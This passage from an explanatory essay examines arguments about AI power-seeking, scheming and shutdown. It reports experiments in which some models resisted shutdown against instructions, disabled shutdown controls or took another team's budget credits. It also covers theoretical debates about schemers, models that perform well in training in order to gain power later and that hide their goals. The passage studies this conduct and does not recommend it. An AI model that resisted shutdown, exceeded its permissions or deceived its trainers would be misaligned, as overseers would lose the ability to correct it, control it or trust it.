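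Tests across a range of ordinary tasks find such behaviour in a minority of cases. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven tasks of the kind a remote office assistant might do, such as saving the results of a training run before a cost-control system ended it, or keeping a cloud service going despite a budget shortfall. Each task had an approved route and a shortcut, such as disabling the shutdown controls or taking credits from another team. The researchers created eight versions of every task and ran each version three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs. They scored each run by checking the state of the computer afterwards, without relying on the model's account of its reasons.

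Models took a shortcut of this kind in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 66 per cent of the cases, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 85 per cent. If models took these shortcuts simply because survival or resources can serve many goals, we would expect the cases to be spread more widely across tasks and developers' models.

The researchers also tested a version in which the approved route didn't work, so the model could complete the task only by breaking the rules. This raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points compared with the ordinary version, though the models still usually didn't take the shortcut. Telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect. These results fit the idea behind instrumental convergence, since the models took the shortcut more often when their task required it. They also suggest that the overall rate was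 low because, in most versions, a model could do everything its task called for without taking anything or resisting anyone. Permuting goals doesn't change whether a model can do this, because that depends on which options the environment provides.

Instructions can also outweigh a task. In the shutdown experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, Grok 4 usually avoided shutdown even after an instruction to comply. Thorstad reports that it still did so 67 per cent of the time when the researchers explained that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. The rate fell to 2 per cent when they said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. The maths problems stayed the same throughout. The researchers changed only how clearly they ranked shutdown above the problems, and no permutation of the maths task would capture that difference.

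More training towards a goal doesn't always increase these tendencies either. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think at 16 stages of its training, using 76 prompts about such things as evading shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each reply expressed reasoning of this kind. The rate was 25 per cent after the model had learned from example answers, and 38 per cent after training on preferences between answers. Reinforcement learning followed, with automatic checks of whether the model's answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding were correct. The rate reached 46 per cent early in this training but fell to 12 per cent by the end.

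The fall is fairly strong evidence against a simple rule that more reinforcement learning means more power-seeking, but the exact rates are uncertain. A second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 69 per cent of replies on average, and on 55 per cent at the peak. The researchers also capped the length of replies. If the model learned to reason for longer during training, the cap could have cut off more of its later replies before it reached a decision, which might explain part of the fall.

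Alparslan and colleagues followed one training run, so their results show how its effects changed over time but not how the model would have turned out with a permuted reward. Testing retargetability directly would mean training many copies of the same model, each with the rewards for shutdown and its alternatives assigned differently, and counting how many avoid shutdown.

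## Is this the same argument as the counting argument for scheming?

Retraining many copies of a model and counting how many avoid shutdown would give a misleading result if some copies behaved well only to pass the test. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. A common argument for expecting schemers also starts from the number of possible goals, so it's easy to mistake for an application of the power-seeking theorems.

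### The strict count and the hazy count

Carlsmith's example is a model that gets a reward for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to do well. What he calls the strict counting argument has four steps:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward. It has to want gold coins in this episode, or something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself.
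2. A schemer can want almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, because any of these goals gives it a reason to do well in training now.
3. So there are more schemers that get high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. Other things equal, we should therefore expect training to select a schemer.

Step 2 assumes that doing well in training is a good way to gain power. Carlsmith isn't sure that it is, partly because training might keep changing the model's goals anyway.

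He also doubts step 4, which treats training as equally likely to select each model. He compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner. Even if the city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may prefer Mexican food. If we don't know his tastes, we may be tempted to spread our guesses over cuisines instead of restaurants.

Even a huge majority of schemer-like goals might not matter much. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can rule out half of the goals that remain. Then 100 extra steps would be enough to offset the majority, and a very large training run may take more than a million steps. A small r offsets a large n in the same way in the bound n × r. Carlsmith adds that the space of goals isn't well defined and seems to be infinite, so "count" loosely refers to a measure that nobody has specified.

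Carlsmith gives more weight to a vaguer version, the hazy counting argument, which he calls unprincipled and informal. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training won't select a schemer. The number of goals still matters here, because many different goals lead to scheming. By contrast, a model could behave well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, but Carlsmith wouldn't take that possibility seriously without further argument.

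Carlsmith's overall estimate is about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model, somewhat better than human, that understands its own situation and has gone through standard training on varied long tasks. The estimate also reflects reasons to expect training to work against schemers. For example, a schemer has to work out that it should play along, which on his toy figures uses about 0.1 per cent of the computation available for each input, while its freedom to have a simpler goal saves at most about 0.0001 per cent of the network's weights.

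### A count that predicts overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parallel argument. A neural network that generalises has to give the right answers to new questions, while one that overfits can answer them in almost any way. There are far more ways to overfit than to generalise, so by the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce networks that overfit.

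They take the numbers from an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on 992 problems. A function drawn at random from all those that fit these 992 would get each remaining problem right with probability 1/19,999. The share of these functions that get more than half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, yet the trained network generalised.

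Networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on data held back from training. These "poisoned" networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Many of them lay close to the networks that ordinary training finds.

The parallel refutes the general rule that training probably produces whatever most of the possibilities have in common, but it does not show that training avoids schemers. Carlsmith makes this point in a reply that returns to Bob, who now lives in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. The city also has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, yet Bob played golf last week. This shows that numbers alone don't determine what Bob does, but it tells us little about where he eats. To rule out schemers,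 critics would have to identify what makes training avoid overfitting and show that it also steers training away from schemers. The obvious candidate is a preference for simplicity, but some schemers may have very simple goals.

Belrose and Pope trace both counts to the principle of indifference, which they reject. They argue that the principle works for dice because people design dice that way. If we treated all of a die's resting angles as equally likely, we would expect it to land on a corner far more often than it does. As in Bertrand's paradox, the probabilities depend on how we describe the possibilities, which is a good reason not to use indifference to infer facts about training. But Carlsmith asks what should replace it. If one of a town's thousand residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems reasonable to spread our suspicion widely, even though nobody designed the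 town to behave like a die.

### Are there goals to count?

A restricted form of the principle of indifference might survive. The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes applying it only to whatever is explanatorily basic, so if X explains Y, we may spread our probabilities evenly over X but not over Y. This would allow the counting argument for scheming if a model had a separate "goal slot" whose contents explained everything it did. The counting argument for overfitting would still fail, because it spreads probability over behaviour rather than over what explains it.

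Belrose and Pope deny that networks work like this. They expect a network to learn many habits, each triggered by its context, which people may summarise as a goal. Keeping a general-purpose planner ready for any goal is inefficient, since it requires storing information that is irrelevant to the present task.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that an explicit objective inside a system would lead to scheming. Their example is a hospital planner that asks a language model for many possible plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice lawsuit. As the planner considers more plans, it will find ones that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate, but it won't start blackmailing the hospital. They conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent.

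The hospital example depends on a classifier that learned from ordinary medical plans, so it is weak evidence about a system that reasons about distant consequences. Carlsmith replies that explicit goals clearly explain some human behaviour, such as when someone books a flight to New York because they want to go there and can see how the flight will get them there. He agrees that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis if a model's goals are only summaries of its habits. Much of the gap between 0.1 and 25 per cent comes from this disagreement, since Carlsmith's figure assumes a goal-directed model.

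### Counting functions and counting weights

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who had presented counting arguments of his own, objected that Belrose and Pope were counting the wrong things. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line. It may seem that there is one way to learn the line and countless ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. But many different programs draw the same line. One can take the shortest and add any comments one likes, whereas a program that memorises the points has less room to spare. Hubinger holds that one should count ways of implementing a function, which for a network means settings of its weights. (Machine learning researchers call the weights "parameters", but they are not the θ of the retargetability theorem.)

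A small example shows how the two counts can disagree. Suppose a network answers every training question correctly, and four of its weights, p, q, c and d, affect only its answers to two new questions. Each of these weights is 0 or 1. The network gets the first new question wrong if p × q × c = 1 and the second wrong if p × q × d = 1. All 16 settings fit the training data:

| Answers to the two new questions | Number of weight settings |
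|---|---|
| Both right | 13 |
| Only the first wrong | 1 |
| Only the second wrong | 1 |
| Both wrong | 1 |

Three of the four functions make a mistake, so a function chosen at random has a 75 per cent chance of making one. If we choose the weights at random instead, the chance is 3/16, or about 19 per cent. It is lower because c and d have no effect unless p and q are both 1, so most settings produce the function that makes no mistake.

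The shares depend on how the network works. If c and d had an effect only when at least one of p and q was 0, the same four functions would be possible, but 9 of the 16 settings would produce a mistake. We therefore can't work out from a list of functions which kind of behaviour takes up more of the weight space.

This answers the overfitting parallel, because functions that generalise may take up most of the weight space even if they are rare among functions. But it also removes the simple reason for expecting schemers. Belrose replied that he could see why someone might think there are more schemers among functions, but that the same claim about weights is empirical and could easily be false. Hubinger accepts that it is hard to draw conclusions about deception from facts about weights.

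Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, tried to reconnect counting and simplicity in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay. A list of goals that starts with "aardvark" and "abacus" is far longer than one that contains only "helpfulness". A specification that leaves the goal blank, so that it takes whatever value is already in memory, is also shorter than one that names helpfulness. Counting and simplicity therefore favour the same conclusion, because a shorter specification leaves more of the memory free to vary. Training wouldn't rule out the odd goals either, since a capable schemer can pursue any of them by giving the right answers in training.

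Byrnes's argument assumes the model can already plan and deceive, and it is strongest if the model has something like a goal slot. He grants that deception takes extra computation, and that counting provides negligible evidence if scheming is ruled out for other reasons.

### Does training sample by volume?

The share of weight space that a function occupies predicts what training will find only if training works roughly like a random draw from the weights that fit the data. According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalise because, among the weights that fit the data, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that don't, so gradient descent needs no special bias towards them.

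Early experiments supported this. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reported that two variants of gradient descent found particular functions about as often as random sampling would. Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, found a strong correlation across a range of networks and datasets, with smaller differences that depended on the training settings. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual form of gradient descent.)

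Later results conflict. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, point out that random sampling generalised worse than gradient descent in experiments with at most 32 training examples, while a different method supported the hypothesis with much more data. They therefore took three small networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1, and estimated how many of the possible weight settings gave each combination of training and test accuracy for training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. Gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew, which could explain why the earlier experiments disagreed.

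The network's width and depth matter too. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied a method that draws random weights until some fit the data. They used matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network. They proved that, under certain conditions, this method eventually does no better than ignoring the data as the network gets wider, but can generalise perfectly as it gets deeper. In their experiments, gradient descent generalised well throughout.

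Belrose has since worked on measuring volume directly. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) found that networks that overfit occupy smaller regions of weight space than networks that generalise. Scherlis and Belrose endorse a moderate form of the volume hypothesis, but think training probably does not sample exactly in proportion to volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) likewise reports that poisoned networks occupy much smaller regions, but notes that many small regions can add up to a large volume. Similarly, each schemer-like goal might occupy very little of weight space while all of them together occupy a great deal.

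Volume is therefore a reasonable but unreliable first guess at what training finds in small networks. None of these studies measured the volume that schemers occupy, and doing so would be very hard. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of randomly drawing Pythia 31M, a small trained language model, is one in 10 to the power of 360 million. An error of 1 per cent in that exponent changes the probability by a factor of 10 to the power of 3.6 million. Unless such errors cancelled out, they would far exceed any plausible difference between the numbers of schemer-like and other goals.

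### Two different counts

The retargetability theorem and the strict argument for scheming both invite an inference from "more" to "more likely", but they count different things:

| | Retargetability theorem | Strict counting argument for scheming |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Parameters in each orbit | Possible models, usually told apart by their goals |
| Is there a proved matching? | Yes, n distinct B-favouring parameters for each A-favouring one | No |
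| Must the cases perform well in training? | No | Yes |
| What a forecast needs | A process that treats an orbit's members alike, or nearly so | Training that is about equally likely to select each model |

When θ is a training reward, the theorem compares what many training set-ups tend to produce. Carlsmith holds the set-up fixed and asks which high-performing model training will produce. An engineer's choice of reward therefore addresses much of the worry about θ but little of the worry about schemers, since a schemer would perform well under that reward.

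A matching for schemers would have to turn each successful non-schemer into n distinct successful schemers. Relabelling outcomes doesn't do this. If a model's only goal is to collect gold coins in the present episode, swapping coins for paperclips in that goal gives a model that ignores the coins and does badly in training. To be a schemer, it would also need a goal that extends into the distant future, and it would have to work out that collecting coins now will help it get paperclips later.

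Krakovna and Kramar's result about shutdown comes closer, because it counts goals that fit a single training process and proves a matching between them. But its proof doesn't carry over to schemers, because it requires the unfamiliar states to be separate from training. Scheming requires them to be connected, since a schemer behaves well in training because of what this will let it do afterwards.

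A matching isn't enough to justify a forecast either, as the addition example shows. For any problem the network didn't see in training, we can take each function that fits the training data and gets that problem right, and change that one answer to get 19,998 functions that fit equally well and get it wrong. No two of the original functions lead to the same altered one, so the conditions for n-retargetability hold with n = 19,998. Yet the trained networks generalise. In this respect the overfitting parallel counts more against forecasts based on the retargetability theorem than against the argument for scheming, which never had a matching.

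Counting weights instead of functions wouldn't supply a matching from non-schemers to schemers. Such a matching would have to preserve volume. Swapping two hidden units does so if their weights start from the same distribution, but it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so it doesn't turn a non-schemer into a schemer.

### Turner on irrelevant counts

In a March 2024 essay inspired by a draft of Belrose and Pope's, Turner argued that the prominent counting arguments provide practically no evidence that pretraining followed by training on human feedback will eventually produce schemers. He wrote that a repaired argument would have to estimate how much of the weight space leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions. In a footnote citing his 2021 and 2022 papers on power-seeking, he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". He also regretted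 the thousands of hours he had spent proving the theorems in those papers.

The footnote's objection is to the theorems' relevance, not their proofs. It accompanies a warning against counting the functions a network might learn. The 2022 theorem counts something slightly different, but the warning applies to it too, because neither count is enough to predict what training will produce. But when a commenter asked whether instrumental convergence fails for the same reason, Hubinger answered that it still provides meaningful evidence of danger, as long as one counts algorithms rather than functions.

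Turner's essay excludes systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously, and he remained worried about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects. Those dangers come from what people ask for, so they don't depend on a count of possible goals.

### Later arguments and measured scheming

The dispute revived after the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argued that a superintelligent AI system would kill everyone. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the case for this conclusion to creationist arguments that working proteins are too rare to have evolved. Evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than drawing new ones at random. The proteins for seeing red and green, for example, are about 96 per cent alike. AI developers similarly start from human data and earlier models. This is a good objection to treating new systems as random draws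 from all possible minds, but it doesn't show what kind of system developers will end up with. Gyges accepts that careless developers could still cause a disaster.

A later reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay made a similar point using the game CoinRun. The agent learned to get the coin once researchers moved it in a couple of per cent of the training episodes, even though countless strange goals would also have fitted those episodes. Another commenter replied that a sound counting argument has always needed a measure over goals, and that on any reasonable measure most goals still differ from human ones. However, CoinRun agents can't scheme, so the result shows how training affects simple goals but not how it affects a model that knows what its trainers want.

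In a forum debate in May 2026, a critic of counting arguments agreed that they provide some evidence, but said the evidence is weaker the further the arguments get from how developers train systems. He imagined listing all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse. Perhaps very few of these animals would have legs, yet evolution has produced legs repeatedly. He thought nobody yet knows how hard it is to build a training process that favours harmlessness as reliably as evolution favours legs.

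Tests of scheming address only part of Carlsmith's argument. In the *SchemeArena* experiments, agents schemed more often when given a long-term goal, which gives some support to his claim in step 2 that many goals can lead to scheming. But the prompt supplied these goals, so the results don't show how often training alone would produce them, as step 4 requires. Testing that would mean looking for long-term goals that nobody gave the model, which a schemer would have a reason to hide.

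## What does the theorem show if no probabilities are attached to parameters?

We can't predict what training will produce by counting goals or parameters, but the retargetability theorem may have other uses. It might expose bad arguments that a system is safe, rule out whole families of designs, or show that a very useful system must carry a certain kind of risk.

### What an argument for safety has to mention

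Suppose that outcomes in A are safe and outcomes in B are not. If a procedure is n-retargetable from A to B, every safe setting has n unsafe variants made from the same numbers. An argument for safety therefore fails if it relies only on features that the safe setting shares with these variants. For example, an engineer might argue that an agent is safe because none of its rewards is above 10, or because it settles for any outcome that is good enough. Both facts remain true when the rewards are shuffled among the outcomes, so the same argument would imply that the n unsafe variants are safe. A sound argument has to use information about which outcomes get the high rewards.

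This reasoning needs no probabilities, and it applies to proposals that people have taken seriously. In 2021 Turner used it to argue against the hope that an agent told to make at least 100 paperclips would be much safer than one told to make as many as possible. Lowering the target doesn't change which outcomes the agent can reach only by first gaining power.

We can also try to measure how much work the designers have to do. By Turner and Tadepalli's lemma, at most 1/(n + 1) of each orbit favours A. One bit of selection halves a set of possibilities, so picking out a setting that favours A takes at least log₂(n + 1) bits:

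| n | Largest possible share of the orbit that favours A | Bits of selection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 2.3 |
| 99 | 1/100 | 6.6 |
| 1,000,000 | about one in a million | 19.9 |

Twenty bits is very little information for a designer to supply. It is the amount in four keystrokes on a 32-key keyboard, and doubling n adds only about one more bit. A short rule can also cover any number of alternatives. Turner imagines a screen that shows a green pixel whenever the agent has sought power, and a utility function that is zero whenever the pixel is lit. If every other outcome is worth more than zero, this rule makes power-seeking unattractive however many ways there are to do it.

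But designers have to supply the right bits. An engineer could specify rewards for a million states to ten decimal places without knowing whether the best plan involves disabling an off switch. Turner considers the green-pixel approach risky because much of the difficulty lies in not knowing what follows from an objective. The number of bits needed also depends on how well the training generalises. If an agent faces 1,000 unrelated choices with n = 4, designers who have to get each one right separately need about 2,300 bits. A general disposition to shut down when asked would cover all 1,000 choices.

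Measuring the burden in bits also requires a probability distribution. The formula compares the designers' choice with a uniform draw from the orbit. If training would already produce a safe setting with probability q, the extra selection needed is log₂(1/q) bits, which is 0.15 bits when q is 90 per cent and 30 bits when q is one in a billion. The result also depends on which outcomes we count. In the earlier *Montezuma's Revenge* examples, keeping the player in the first room takes at least 2 bits if we count items and 6.7 if we count screens. Without any assumption about probabilities, then, the theorem can show that an argument for safety is incomplete, but it can't show how large the gap is.

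Thorstad places the burden of proof on those who claim that AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, because such a strong claim needs a correspondingly strong argument. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Placing the burden there doesn't make a bad argument for safety any better, but it does mean that refuting one isn't evidence of catastrophe. B may also be harmless if it only means staying in operation. Turner and Tadepalli, for example, mention a robotic cartographer whose owners want it to prevent its own deactivation.

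### Combining rules doesn't help

Turner also concluded from the theorem on EU-determined rules that no way of combining such rules avoids the orbit-level tendency. For example, a designer might try to make Pac-Man less ambitious by discarding any outcome worth more than 8 and then taking the best of the rest. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, this agent always takes the outcome worth 5, which is a fruit in four of the six rows. The designer could add a second agent that vetoes some choices, or a third that breaks ties, but the whole system's choices would still depend only on the outcomes' utilities.

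Turner and Tadepalli prove that if relabelling the options and the utilities together leaves each component's output unchanged, it also leaves the output of a combination of the components unchanged, even if the combination multiplies two outputs and adds a third. Their proof that the tendency carries over also requires that the combination's output not decrease when any component's output increases.

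That requirement excludes an agent whose designer has reversed a maximiser's choices, so that Pac-Man runs into the ghost whenever a fruit is best and takes a fruit whenever the ghost is best. This agent dies in four of the six rows, but it has to know which outcome is the ghost, so its choices no longer depend only on expected utilities. Turner's claim still holds for any combination that itself chooses among the options on the basis of their expected utilities.

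This result helps designers because it shows that making an agent optimise less hard can't remove the tendency. But it concerns a rule whose utility function is still undecided. A maximiser that values shutdown above all else will shut down every time, and it is as EU-determined as any other maximiser. The result therefore shows that the safety of such agents has to come from the utility function rather than the rule, not that the agents are unsafe.

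Designers can also fix part of the utility function. Suppose they always add 11 to the ghost's utility before Pac-Man chooses. If users assign 10, 5 and 0 to the outcomes, Pac-Man chooses the ghost in all six possible orders. The agent still maximises a utility function, and more permutations of its final utilities would still lead it to survive than to die, but users can't permute those. Whether the design avoids the tendency to survive therefore depends on which numbers people can change.

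### Caring about means

A rule can escape the theorem by treating two options with equal expected utility differently, as the quantiliser that copied beginners' play did. An agent might also escape it by caring about how it achieves its goals. In the forum discussion of the 2022 paper, a commenter linked Turner's claim about combinations to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, and suggested that both may point to a general principle that agents that accept correction and shutdown must care about means, not just ends.

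*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley 2024) considers an agent with a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. Each action affects only the probability of a press. Thornley's First Theorem shows that an agent meeting six conditions will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed.

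Most of the conditions are ordinary requirements, such as planning at least one step ahead and having transitive preferences. The important one here is that the agent is indifferent between two courses of events that differ only in whether it has tried to manipulate the button.

A small example shows what happens if we drop that condition. Suppose staying on is worth 10 to an agent and being shut down is worth 4. People will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5, or 0.1 if the agent interferes. Interfering raises the agent's expected utility from 7 to 9.4, a gain of 2.4. If the agent dislikes interfering enough to subtract 3 from its expected utility for doing so, it doesn't interfere. But if staying on becomes worth 20, the gain rises to 6.4 and the agent interferes.

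Thornley therefore doubts that training an agent to dislike manipulating the button would give us real assurance. The dislike would have to be strong enough in all likely circumstances, and general enough to cover methods of manipulation that nobody thought of during training. A comment on the forum post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* makes a related point about current language models. If training makes a model want to remain helpful and honest in the future, the model has a reason to preserve itself, unless something else it cares about overrides that reason.

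*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes dealing with the question of strength by giving an instruction to shut down lexical priority over the agent's other tasks, which means that no amount of success at those tasks can outweigh it. The agent prefers shutdown only when someone has asked for it, so it can still be useful the rest of the time. The paper acknowledges that such a preference is hard to learn from data about what people prefer. The agent would still have to recognise every way of evading shutdown as evasion.

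The commenter's principle needs two qualifications. First, an agent can care about means and still maximise expected utility, because its outcomes can include its own actions. Thornley's agents, for instance, have preferences over whole sequences of states and actions. Second, the agent has to care about the right means. When goals cover everything an agent sees and does, the tendency towards power disappears, as in the three-move game, but no tendency to leave the button alone replaces it. Turner concludes in *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives* that we can't predict anything about what such an agent will do just from knowing that it is coherent, meaning that it chooses as if it were maximising some expected utility. An agent with arbitrary preferences about means is as likely to enjoy pressing buttons as to avoid it.

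An agent that cares only about ends might also accept shutdown. Thorstad points out that a request to shut down is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose the agent in the example receives such a request and then thinks staying on has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a disaster worth −100. Staying on is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the agent prefers to be shut down. This argument works only if the agent believes the warning and cares about the disaster.

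Thorstad's other answer does rely on means. His dog would rather eat what it picks up on a walk, but it drops it when asked. An agent that respected requests in this way would care whether it had interfered with the button after being asked to shut down, and Thornley's theorem wouldn't apply to it. Thornley's doubts about strength and generality remain, but they concern what training can achieve rather than how many utility functions there are.

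### Does usefulness require retargetability?

Turner and Tadepalli point out that a training method is more useful when people can apply it to more tasks, which also suggests a trade-off. If usefulness requires retargetability, developers who want more useful systems will make them more retargetable, whatever goals they intend the systems to have.

The argument works well when the tasks themselves require B. For example, someone may want a system to keep a website running for a year or manage a large budget. A system that nobody can direct towards staying in operation or controlling resources can't do these jobs. As people ask for longer and more ambitious projects, more of their requests will require B.

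But a system can be useful for many tasks without responding to every permutation of outcomes. Suppose an assistant offers five services and could perform each while either accepting shutdown (A) or resisting it (B). There are then ten outcomes, and 3,628,800 ways to assign ten different utilities to them. Users only need to choose among the five services. If the assistant accepts shutdown whichever service they choose, none of the 120 ways to rearrange the services makes it resist. Users can redirect it as fully as they need to, but it isn't retargetable from A to B.

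This example assumes that developers can separate doing a task well from wanting to continue. Thornley's Second Theorem gives a reason to doubt this without using permutations. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover from 0 to 5 of them in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the length is the same. Suppose also that its preferences are transitive, don't depend on what else is available, and are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one life to the other, and so may have a reason to interfere with the button.

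Some researchers have tried to drop the completeness assumption. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button made the game longer. They rewarded the agents for choosing evenly between short and long games, and for collecting as many coins as possible in whichever length they chose. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly. So, at least in a toy setting, an agent can pursue a goal competently without trying to keep itself running longer.

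Thorstad objects that this makes agents perform worse when a longer life would do good. If a short game yields 1 coin and a long one yields 9, an agent that is equally likely to choose either gets 5 on average, whereas an ordinary agent gets 9. Thorstad notes that adding coins to the long game can make the loss as large as one likes. The loss is limited as a proportion, though. With two possible lengths, the agent always gets more than half of what the ordinary agent gets. An assistant whose services take a few minutes would lose much less than one that has to run a website for a year.

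The claim that usefulness requires retargetability is more convincing for training methods than for finished systems, because users of a finished system may have no way to change what the developer rewarded. A training method that can teach any behaviour a developer rewards can presumably also teach a system to resist shutdown. It is hard to see how to remove that ability without making the method worse at teaching other things.
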